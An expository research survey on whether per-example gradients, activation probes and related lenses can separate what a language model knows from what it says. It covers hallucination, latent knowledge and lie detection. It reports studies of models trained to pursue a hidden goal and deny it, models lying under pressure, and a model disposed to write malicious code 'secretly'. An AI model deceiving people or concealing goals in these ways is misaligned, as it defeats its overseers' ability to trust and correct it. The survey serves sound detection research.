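# Can per-example gradients reveal what a language model knows versus what it says?

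## What a per-example gradient is, and what it means for a model to know or to lie

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers tuned during training to predict text well. For any piece of text, a computer can calculate how each weight would need to change to make that text more likely. Researchers call the resulting list of numbers a per-example gradient. Several groups have asked whether the gradient of a model's own answer differs when the answer is false, unsupported or dishonest, in cases where the wording doesn't reveal this.

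One trivia question in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is which famous band made its live debut at a club called the Boardwalk. The answer is Oasis. If a model says it was the Stone Roses, that reply could have come about in at least four ways.

The model may never have learned the fact, because the training text hardly mentioned the club, and named a plausible band instead. Or it may have learned a misconception, because enough web pages credited the Stone Roses, and now repeats it. It may also have learned the fact but failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model can correctly say where Oasis first played and still fail when given the club and asked for the band. Only the fourth possibility is a lie in the ordinary sense, where the model says "Oasis" whenever someone asks plainly but named the wrong band here because something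 in the prompt rewarded a wrong answer.

All four replies have identical wording. Whether the answer is correct, whether the model knows it, and whether the model is being honest are therefore separate questions, and a detector that identifies correct answers may not help with the other two.

### From next-token probabilities to a gradient

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks the next token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

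The same machinery can score text that the model did not write. Feed in a question x followed by a target text y, and read off the probability that the model gives to each token of y in turn. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

L(x, y; θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights and yₜ for the t-th token of the target. If "Oasis" splits into two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80. If both tokens have a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is 13.8. If every token has a probability of 1, the loss is zero. Some studies divide the sum by the number of tokens, so that long answers don't have a higher loss just because they are long.

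Computing the loss takes a forward pass through the network, from input to output. The backward pass then works from the loss back through each layer, using the chain rule to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Software does this automatically, but *Deep learning for pedestrians* (Boué, 2025) works the derivatives out by hand for each type of layer in a small GPT-like network. The derivatives for one target text form a vector called its per-example gradient, ∇θ L(x, y; θ). A positive entry means that raising that weight would make the text less likely, and a negative entry means the reverse. The length of the vector is the gradient norm. The weights change only if an optimiser then uses the gradient to update them.

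Training updates the weights using the average of the per-example gradients in a batch. *The Life of a Token* (2026) says a batch usually contains roughly one to ten million tokens. Nobody can recover the individual gradients from the average, and ordinary training software never computes them separately. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) explains that the software stacks the quantities for all tokens in the batch and gets the aggregate from a single matrix multiplication.

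Anyone who wants per-example gradients therefore has to do extra work, and the results are bulky. In a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the gradient for one text is

Σₜ gₜ ⊗ aₜ

where aₜ is the layer's input at token t, gₜ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and ⊗ is the outer product, which turns two vectors into a matrix. That matrix is as large as the weight matrix itself. For a model with eight billion weights, a single gradient at two bytes per number fills 16 gigabytes.

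One remedy is to compute gradients for only a few layers. Another is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that freezes each large weight matrix and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter for it holds about 65,000. *Traceprop* (2026) describes a system that logs per-example gradients for such adapters during training, and reports a check in which the logged gradients pointed in exactly the same direction as gradients computed one text at a time. However, an adapter's gradient shows only how the adapter would change. It leaves out the frozen weights, which presumably hold most of what the model learned before fine-tuning.

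### Three choices of target text

In the formula, y does not have to be what the model actually said. Studies have used different targets for y, and a result obtained with one target may not hold for another.

The obvious choice of label is the model's own answer, which gives an own-output gradient. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, generate the model's answer by greedy decoding and treat it as the correct label. They also mask filler words, so in "Inception was directed by Christopher Nolan", only the director's name contributes to the loss. The gradient then describes how the weights would change if the model were trained to make the same answer more likely.

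A researcher can instead write in an alternative answer, such as "Oasis" where the model said "the Stone Roses", and compare the two gradients. But someone has to supply the alternative, and supplying the correct one requires the knowledge that the detector is meant to provide. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) discusses a similar choice for lie detectors in general. Most detectors run on statements the model made itself. A researcher could also ask the model whether it had answered as a fully informed user would wish, write in "yes" as its reply, and check whether the detector classifies that "yes" as a lie. The team considers it an open question whether such detectors are practical.

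The remaining option is to use a fixed reply as the target. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses "Sure" and "Unfortunately" for every question, whatever the model answered. This makes the gradients comparable across questions, but the model's answer never enters the calculation. If a model answered "Oasis" on one run and "the Stone Roses" on the next, both runs would have the same fixed-reply gradient. (*Grad Detect* avoids this problem by decoding greedily, so each question has only one answer.) At best, then, such a gradient can identify questions the model tends to get wrong, but it cannot distinguish a true answer from a false one to the same prompt.

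### Knowing without saying

Latent knowledge is information that a model holds and can use but does not state in a given answer. To test whether such information exists, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a way to measure it. A function uses information from the model to score correct and incorrect candidate answers to a question. The model's knowledge K, relative to that function, is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. An external function uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal function may also use the model's intermediate computations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function yields a clearly higher K than every external one.

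The study covered about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors) and three models with seven to nine billion weights each. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, added the true answer if it was missing, and had another language model mark each candidate as right or wrong. They tried three external scores. Two measure answer confidence, which is the probability the model gives to the answer, with and without a correction for length. The third, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the token "True" when it is shown the question with a candidate answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from an activation probe, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states (the vectors that pass from layer to layer) for about 2,000 other questions.

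The probe measured more knowledge than any external score in all twelve combinations of model and fact type. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For example, when asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma put a probability of 0.76 on "BMW", since BMW makes an engine called B58. It put 0.012 on "Volvo" and almost zero on "Volvo Buses", which never appeared in 1,000 samples. Of the eight correct–incorrect answer pairs, answer confidence ranked three correctly, P(True) five, and the probe all eight.

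In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

The comparison was arguably uneven, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled answers and the external scores did not. In practice, "every external function" meant three, and each question was worded only one way. Still, K guards against a common mistake because it compares answers to the same question. Most work on detectors reports a related measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC usually pools answers to all questions, so a detector that has only learned which questions are hard can get a respectable score without any information about which answers are right. Gekhman and colleagues similarly note that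 recognising an answer as wrong does not amount to knowing the right one.

Two later studies reach a similar conclusion from behaviour alone, without a trained probe. Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it without the passage, in two wordings and both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, frontier models of late 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning before they answered. Letting such models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not directly know. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages but directly recalled only 63.3%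 of those.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them finish. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens, while a random first token made the results worse. Sok and colleagues acknowledge that a correct first token leaks information, so a corrected error does not prove that the model had stored the answer. They add that the models solved most of the same questions when allowed to reason before answering, which they could hardly do without knowing the fact.

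So recall failures are common, and in strong models they may be more common than missing knowledge. This is a problem for a gradient detector, because if it flags the Stone Roses answer, the model could either lack the fact or have stored it but failed to recall it.

### Hallucination, confabulation and stubborn error

Researchers use the word *hallucination* loosely. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define it as fluent text that is inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% reserved it for confident errors. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so. The word is least confusing when it means a false statement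 presented as fact, whatever the cause.

A confabulation is a hallucination that arises because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, but two prominent tests disagree on how to recognise one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, look for answers that vary arbitrarily. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, with nothing changed except the random seed. Kim and colleagues look for an answer that stays wrong under every rewording, instruction and decoding setting they try. By their test, the sotorasib error is not a confabulation, because the model sometimes answers correctly. They would call it a semantic illusion, a mistake about something the model can get right. A claim to detect confabulations therefore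 means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

Farquhar and colleagues built their detector on arbitrariness. Semantic entropy works by sampling about ten answers to a question and grouping those that mean the same, which the method judges by whether each answer implies the other. It then computes

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

over the groups c, where p(c) is the share of probability that falls in each group. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of zero, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. Over 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a classifier on hidden states. It needs no labelled examples, which makes it a natural yardstick for gradient methods.

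Measuring entropy misses stubborn errors, which are false answers that the model gives confidently and repeats when sampled again, because their entropy is low, like that of a fact the model knows well. Liew and colleagues contrast them with transient errors, which scatter over many different answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that transient errors become much rarer as models grow, while stubborn ones stay as frequent or become more so, and that all four types of detector it examines struggle with stubborn errors. Detecting these errors is therefore where gradients could best justify their extra computation.

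A model can repeat a wrong answer confidently without having learned a misconception, so confidence and repetition don't show what it has stored. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted hallucinations by whether the model could give the right answer under plain prompting and by how certain it was of the wrong one. All four combinations are possible, and errors that were certain despite available knowledge occurred at rates of 9% to 43%. To test this sorting, they shifted the models' hidden states in a direction meant to favour correct answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors where the knowledge was available and under 8% where it was not. The difference supports the sorting, although most errors of both kinds remained.

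### Lying, and the trouble with belief

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, with the intent that someone accept the statement as true. They define inaccuracy as holding a false belief. They treat the model's answer to neutral questions as its belief, provided that the answer is consistent. A model that has come to believe the Stone Roses story and repeats it is therefore inaccurate but honest.

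Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60).

Researchers disagree about whether a lie requires intent. Ren and colleagues include intent in their definition, but they build it into their scenarios and do not check for it in each answer. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) drops intent and counts any false statement that the model believes to be false as a lie. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) also leaves intent aside and aims to detect what it calls knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. It notes that such a statement can be true if the model's belief is mistaken. Simhi and colleagues go much further and call any hallucination that departs from the model's internal knowledge "dishonest".

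The last usage has the odd consequence of making every recall failure dishonest. A model that cannot recall Oasis may name the Stone Roses instead, and it will give the same answer when asked neutrally. The neutral-question standard therefore treats the Stone Roses as the model's belief and counts the answer as an honest mistake. But a probe over the hidden states may rank Oasis first, and by that measure the answer contradicts the model's own knowledge. A gradient signal that responded to any mismatch between stored fact and stated answer would respond to forgetful models as well as lying ones, which is why some studies label an answer as a lie only after comparing it with the model's own neutral answer.

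Even that precaution can fail. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt meant to induce lying sometimes changes what the model believes, so that the "lie" is sincere within its context. A model told to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions. A model trained to give a false reply to a trigger may have learned a reflex with no belief behind it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

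The best case for looking inside a model comes from an experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues. They compared two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. One has no such goal, and the other was trained to pursue it and to deny it. The transcripts match, so no reader, human or machine, could tell which denial was honest. An activation probe separated the honest denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. The team had trained the probe on other material, mostly statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation, so it could not have learned quirks of these two models.

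## What theory says a gradient can and cannot contain

In its last step, a language model multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. These scores determine the token probabilities. The gradient with respect to this matrix is simple enough to write out in full, and the formula shows much of what a gradient's length can reveal.

### The gradient of the output matrix

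Let h be the final hidden state at one position in the text, and let wₖ be the row of the output matrix W that belongs to token k. The model computes a score zₖ = wₖ · h for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the target is token y, the loss is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is pₖ for every token except the target, and p_y − 1 for the target. Together these numbers make up the error vector r = p − e_y, where e_y has a 1 in the target's place and zeros elsewhere. Since the derivative of zₖ with respect to wₖ is just h, the chain rule gives

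∇_W L = r ⊗ h

Row k of the gradient is therefore a copy of the hidden state multiplied by token k's error. Two facts about outer products then give the length of such a gradient, and the dot product between the gradients of two different texts:

‖r ⊗ h‖ = ‖r‖ ‖h‖

⟨r ⊗ h, r′ ⊗ h′⟩ = (r · r′)(h · h′)

The forward pass supplies both the probabilities and the hidden state, so neither factor needs a backward pass. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this to search for influential training examples in models with up to 32 billion weights. But a lie detector can't get any information from the gradient at the output matrix that isn't already in the final hidden state, the probabilities and the answer.

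The output matrix also makes up a large part of the full gradient. Ran and colleagues measured the squared length of each layer's gradient on web text and found that the output matrix's was up to 27.8 times the average layer's, with the highest ratio in the largest model. But a model of that size has dozens of layers, and their combined squared length may still be larger than the output matrix's.

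### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the hidden state has length 10, and the first token is the target. The table compares three cases.

| Probabilities | Error vector | Norm of the log-probability gradient | Norm of the probability gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) | (−0.1, 0.07, 0.03) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (−0.9, 0.6, 0.3) | 11.2 | 1.1 |

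In the top row the error vector has length √(0.1² + 0.07² + 0.03²) = 0.126, and multiplying by 10 gives 1.3. The log-probability gradient is the loss gradient with its sign reversed, so the two have the same length.

The gradient's length shrinks as the target's probability, π, grows, and little else affects it. The other tokens share the remaining 1 − π. If they share it equally, the error vector is at its shortest, and with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens its length is almost exactly 1 − π. If one token has all of it, the error vector is √2 times as long. For a given π, the split among the other tokens can therefore change the length by at most 41%. The only other influence is the length of the hidden state.

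Suppose a model gives the wrong answer "the Stone Roses" a probability of 0.9 on the Boardwalk question, and gives a correct answer to another question the same probability. The two gradients at the output matrix will be about equally long unless the hidden states differ in length. Gradient size mostly reflects confidence, so it is least useful for detecting errors the model makes confidently.

Earlier layers could in principle behave differently. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that, for a single token, the derivative of the training objective with respect to any layer's output has a length between two multiples of 1 − π. The proof assumes that each layer stretches or shrinks vectors only within fixed limits, and these limits multiply across layers. If each of 28 layers could lengthen or shorten a vector by 10%, the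 upper bound would be about 280 times the lower one, so the length could still depend heavily on things other than π.

The measurements are more persuasive than the theorem. In a model with seven billion weights, Yang and colleagues found that the length of the gradient over all weights was roughly proportional to 1 − π. *GMTS* (2026), a study of which tokens matter most in reinforcement learning, found that gradient length plotted against the entropy of the model's next-token prediction is approximately a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Both studies looked at single tokens during training for reasoning tasks, so gradients over whole factual answers could still contain information beyond the model's confidence. But the results mean that a detector using gradient length has to outperform one using confidence alone before its success can be credited to the gradient.

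### What to differentiate

The last column of the table shows how much a gradient's length depends on whether we differentiate the probability or its logarithm, a choice that is easy to overlook. Because ∇p = p ∇log p, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. For one token with probability π, the length of the probability gradient is roughly proportional to π(1 − π), which peaks at a probability of one half. Tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both have a probability gradient of length 1.1, although the lengths of their log-probability gradients differ by a factor of nine.

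A detector that flags long gradients would therefore treat the bottom row as highly suspicious under one definition and as unremarkable under the other. Both definitions are in use. Liew and colleagues differentiate the loss, while Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, differentiate the average probability of the answer's tokens to estimate uncertainty. (Greedy decoding would never produce the bottom row, because the second token is more probable. Such a target arises when the model samples, or when a researcher writes it in.)

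*ConfPO* (2025) expresses the length of the log-probability gradient as the length of the probability gradient divided by the probability, and examines which of the two accounts for more of the variation. The probability did in both models tested, which had seven and eight billion parameters. Dividing by the probability therefore tends to obscure whatever other information the numerator contains.

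The same argument came up some years earlier in work on image classifiers. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) introduced GradNorm, a score for detecting images unlike those in a network's training data. GradNorm measures the gradient of the mismatch between the network's output and a uniform distribution over the classes. The paper showed that at the last layer this score is the product of the size of the hidden state and a function of the output probabilities, and it presented this combination as an advantage of gradients.

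Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same formula. They argued that if the score is a product of two forward-pass quantities, there is no need to compute the gradient. On six pairings of small image datasets, GradNorm reached an average AUROC of 0.906 and the best of their own gradient scores reached 0.926. The probability terms alone, without a gradient, reached 0.933 and 0.935. On the larger ImageNet benchmark, the hidden state helped, but a product of its size and another output score beat GradNorm by 0.879 to 0.864.

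The choice of gradient score also mattered in Igoe and colleagues' experiments. On the small datasets, average AUROC ranged from 0.725 to 0.926 across the scores they tried, depending on which labels they used and whether they averaged before or after taking the norm. Including the deeper layers brought modest gains at best. They tested classifiers with between ten and a thousand classes, which are very different from a model that writes sentences, but any gradient detector for language models needs the same comparison.

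### Direction

Reducing a gradient to its length discards nearly all the information in it. The direction preserves the hidden state, so a classifier given the whole output-matrix gradient has roughly the same information as an activation probe on the final layer.

The dot-product formula shows when two gradients point the same way. In the middle row of the table, the error vector is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) when the first token is the target and (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) when the second is. Their dot product is −0.42. The hidden state is the same in both cases, so the gradients' dot product is −42. The gradients point in largely opposite directions because making one answer more likely takes probability from the other. Comparing a model's answer with a written-in alternative will therefore yield a large difference whichever of the two is true.

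When two texts are compared, the error term responds strongly to the words they share. In a small demonstration, Ran and colleagues ranked sentences by their similarity to the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket." With the raw gradient at the output matrix, a sentence about cat food and blanket orders ranked above the paraphrase "Feline dozing on coverlet". Translating the errors into the space of token vectors, where related words lie close together, reversed the order. A classifier trained on raw gradients can therefore learn which words tend to appear in wrong answers, and do well on a test set that contains the same words.

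The gradient of an answer with several tokens is the sum of the gradients at each position, so its squared length includes a dot product for every pair of positions. These terms can reinforce or cancel one another, so two answers whose tokens have the same probabilities can still have gradients of different lengths.

### Why a model's own answers cancel out

Over everything a model might answer to a question, the log-probability gradient averages to zero. The proof takes one line:

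Σ_y p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ_y ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ_y p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the model's weights can't change their sum. In the middle row of the table, the three possible targets have the error vectors (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.3, −0.8). If each vector is multiplied by its target's probability (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), the results sum to zero in every position.

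A model that trains repeatedly on its own answers usually becomes more certain of them. The zero average implies that self-training alone cannot cause this, at least for small steps, and *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tests that implication. When the model made a single pass over exact samples from its own distribution, its entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later. The usual recipe, which excludes the least likely tokens and trains on each answer twice, made the model steadily more certain.

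For own-output gradients, the zero average means that each gradient describes how one answer departs from the model's average answer to the same question. Suppose a model answers a question truthfully with probability q. Let G_T be the average gradient of its true answers and G_F the average gradient of its false ones. Then

q G_T + (1 − q) G_F = 0, so G_T = −((1 − q)/q) G_F

The average gradient of the model's true answers to a question points in exactly the opposite direction from the average gradient of its false answers, and the rarer kind of answer has the longer average. If the model is right one time in five, the average for its true answers is four times as long as the average for its false ones. A rule that treats long gradients as a sign of falsehood can therefore get true and false backwards on the questions where the model is usually wrong. A direction separates the two groups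 unless both averages are zero, but the algebra doesn't determine which group is true. To identify the true group, someone has to supply labels or find a direction that works across many questions.

The vectors cancel, but their lengths don't. At the output matrix, the average squared length is ‖h‖²(1 − Σpₖ²), which again measures how widely the model spreads its probability.

According to *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), the result holds only if the samples come from the same distribution that the loss scores and the loss covers the complete answer, including the point where it stops. The cancellation may fail if a study leaves out part of the answer or weights answers by length. Liew and colleagues mask filler words, and several methods divide by the number of tokens, so the cancellation may not hold for their gradients. It also does not hold for greedy decoding or fixed-reply gradients.

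### Can a gradient contain a fact the model lacks?

A more general argument covers every layer and every choice of target text. It goes as follows.

1. For a given set of weights, the gradient is a function of the question and the target text. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same numbers.
2. In an own-output gradient, the model supplies the target too. The weights, the question and the random choices made in sampling then fix the result completely.
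3. Facts about the world reach the weights only through training data, and they reach the question only if its author put them there.
4. So if two possible worlds would have led to the same training data and the same question, the gradient is identical in both, even if the answer is true in one and false in the other.

A gradient can therefore track the truth only where the model's computation already does. Suppose every published account were wrong and Oasis actually made its debut somewhere other than the Boardwalk. A model trained on those accounts would have the same weights as one trained on identically worded accounts that were true, so the gradient of the answer "Oasis" would also be the same.

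I think the weak point, if there is one, is the phrase "where the model's computation already does", which covers very different situations.

If the model credits the Stone Roses because its training text did, nothing in the gradient calculation marks the answer as false, though conflicting accounts in that text may leave an indirect trace. If the model never learned the fact, it may have low confidence in its answer. If it has stored "Oasis" but fails to recall it or lies, the correct answer is in the weights, but this argument doesn't settle whether a gradient can reveal it.

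The same point follows from the data processing inequality: computing on data cannot increase what it reveals about something else. Formally, I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, t is any function, X is the text of the question and answer, and Y is whether the answer is true. With the weights fixed, hidden states and gradients are both functions of the text, so neither can hold more information about truth than the text itself. This limit does not rule out a practical advantage from reading a model's internals, since the activation probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained ranked answers better than the model's own output probabilities did.

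Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, resolve the puzzle by limiting the reader. An encrypted message holds as much information as the plain text, but only for someone with unlimited computing power. They therefore choose a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and define

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

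Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can reach without X. The difference between them equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, but with a smaller V, processing X can increase the difference, as decryption does. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) makes the same observation about learned representations, which cannot hold more information than the input but can hold more information that a limited predictor can use.

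### What gradients may make easier to read

This opens the way to a reply on behalf of gradients. An activation probe on one layer sees what the model has computed up to that point. The gradient at the same layer combines those activations with a backward vector

g = Jᵀ Wᵀ r

where J holds the derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to the layer's output. (This ignores the rescaling step before the output matrix, and for simplicity follows a single position.) J depends on the weights of all the later layers. The gradient therefore reflects how the rest of the network would respond to small changes in the layer's output, which a probe would otherwise have to work out from labelled examples.

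Mu, Liang and Li (2020), in *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*, give this idea a precise form. If a network's output is F and its weights shift by a small amount Δ, then

F(x; θ + Δ) ≈ F(x; θ) + ∇θ F(x; θ) · Δ

A linear classifier trained on the gradient can learn Δ as its own weights, and so approximate the result of fine-tuning the network itself for the task. In experiments with image networks, a classifier using both gradients and activations beat one using activations alone in every setting. It also had many more weights to fit, which helps when labels are plentiful but makes overfitting more likely when they are scarce.

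Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2026) argue in *AURORA* that gradients add a complementary signal for language models, because they show how a model would change to fit an answer. The theory allows this but doesn't make it likely. For a given model, J is a function of the activations, so the gradient adds computation but no new information. A probe that reads several layers also has access to what the later layers produced. Their argument is strongest against a probe confined to one layer, and experiments are needed to show whether it holds in a fairer comparison.

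### Reading gradients as words

If gradients make something easier to read, we might be able to read it directly. The logit lens, a method from 2020, multiplies an intermediate hidden state by the output matrix to see which tokens score highest. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to the backward pass.

Each token adds one outer product to a layer's gradient, so the gradient for a text of n tokens has rank at most n. A researcher can therefore inspect a few dozen vectors instead of a matrix with millions of entries. In tests on GPT-2 and Llama 2 with 100 prompts, the rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5% of the time in every layer but the last.

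The vector that starts the backward pass also has a simple reading. It is Wᵀr, or

Σₖ pₖ wₖ − w_y

which is the average token vector the model expected, minus the vector of the target. Connections that skip over layers carry it far back into the network. When Katz and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "Obama grew up in" with "Paris" as the target, the gradients in most layers decoded to "Paris", and some to related words such as "Macron".

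Katz and colleagues describe the resulting update as "imprint and shift". The network's blocks each contain a pair of matrices, which seem to store much of its factual knowledge. A training step adds copies of the current input to the first matrix, or subtracts them, so that the block responds differently to similar inputs later. It then shifts the second matrix so that the block's output moves towards the target's vector. Katz and colleagues used this to edit facts without a backward pass, by writing the target's vector into one matrix. The edits worked about as well as those of leading methods on the original prompt, but carried over to paraphrases less well than edits made with ROME, one of those methods.

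This result is discouraging for detecting false answers, because the word that stands out in the gradient is the target, which the researcher supplied. Decoding the own-output gradient of "the Stone Roses" would most likely return "Stone Roses". Rival answers appear in the starting vector with the opposite sign, but only in proportion to their probability, which the forward pass already gives. In the Volvo B58 example, the correct answer had almost no probability, so it would be almost absent from that vector. Any trace of it in the gradient would have to come from the hidden states or from the way later layers transform the error.

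Katz and colleagues also caution that readings from early layers are unreliable. Their analysis leaves out the attention layers, which move information between positions. *Reversed Attention* (2024) examines the backward pass in those layers.

A more recent method that uses derivatives to read hidden states offers the reply some support. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, describes this method, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it computes the derivatives of the final hidden states with respect to that layer's hidden states and averages them over token positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying a hidden state by this average, and then by the output matrix, gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. The logit lens assumes that all layers encode words in the same way. The Jacobian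 lens corrects for differences between layers and produces readable words at earlier layers where the logit lens does not.

Some of those words never appear in the output. In a model that the researchers describe as disposed to write malicious code, the lens listed "secretly" and "trick". A lie detector needs to find this kind of unspoken content, and derivatives through the later layers helped to expose it. But the method averages its derivatives over many prompts and differentiates with respect to hidden states, so its success may not extend to per-example gradients. A listed word also shows only what the model is disposed to say, which may be false.

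Other researchers have already adopted the lens. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for instance, uses it to describe what particular directions in a model's hidden states make the model likely to say. However, the Anthropic team found the readings noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and the lens covers only single-token concepts. A post titled *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* also reports a failure to reproduce the method on that much smaller model.

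## Gradient size and loss sharpness as signs of a false answer

A detector built without labelled answers has to rely on a hypothesis about why false answers would have unusual gradients. Researchers have proposed two. The first is that a large gradient marks an answer that the training data did not settle. The second is that errors a model repeats with confidence lie in narrow, steep regions of the loss, while well-learned facts lie in wide, gently sloping ones.

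### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the part of a prediction's uncertainty that would remain even with more training data, for instance because a question has several acceptable answers. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that comes from too little training data.

The usual formal treatment is Bayesian. Many settings of the weights would fit the training data about as well as the one the optimiser found, and a posterior distribution gives each setting a probability. Let p(θ) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives a particular answer. The variance in whether that answer appears splits into two terms:

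Var = E_θ[p(θ)(1 − p(θ))] + Var_θ[p(θ)]

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic. Suppose two settings of the weights are equally plausible. If both give "Oasis" a probability of 0.5, the first term is 0.25 and the second is zero. If one gives it a probability of 1 and the other 0, the first term is zero and the second is 0.25. In the second case, a model with either setting would look completely certain, so its output probabilities would not reveal the epistemic uncertainty.

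The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the formula suggests. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out that it depends on how the problem is set up. Two classes that overlap on one measured feature may separate once a second is added, so uncertainty that looked irreducible can turn out to be reducible. Liang and colleagues also note that several recent papers reject the classical Bayesian reading for language models.

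Neither term measures whether an answer is true. If most web pages attributed the Boardwalk debut to the Stone Roses, the model would give that answer under nearly every plausible setting of its weights, and epistemic uncertainty about the wrong answer would be low.

### Deriving the squared gradient norm

Nobody can compute the posterior of a large language model. Grünefeld and colleagues replace it with a gradient in three steps.

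1. Near the trained weights θ*, approximate the answer's probability by a straight line: p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*), where g is the gradient of the probability at θ*.
2. Take the variance over the posterior. The constant p(θ*) contributes nothing, which leaves Var_θ[p(θ)] ≈ gᵀΣg, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights.
3. Assume that Σ is isotropic, meaning that every weight is equally uncertain and no two vary together. Then Σ = σ²I, and the estimate becomes σ²‖g‖². Since σ² is the same for every answer from one model, it can't affect their ranking, and the final score is ‖g‖².

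The same expansion estimates aleatoric uncertainty as p(1 − p), the output variance at the trained weights, which takes only a forward pass to compute.

For an answer of T tokens, Grünefeld and colleagues differentiate the average token probability. The squared length is then

‖ḡ‖² = (1/T²)(Σₜ ‖gₜ‖² + Σ_{t≠s} gₜ · gₛ)

where gₜ is the gradient of token t's probability. If the tokens' gradients are unrelated, the dot products are near zero and the score falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. Twenty tokens with gradients of length 1 would score 0.05, against 0.2 for five such tokens.

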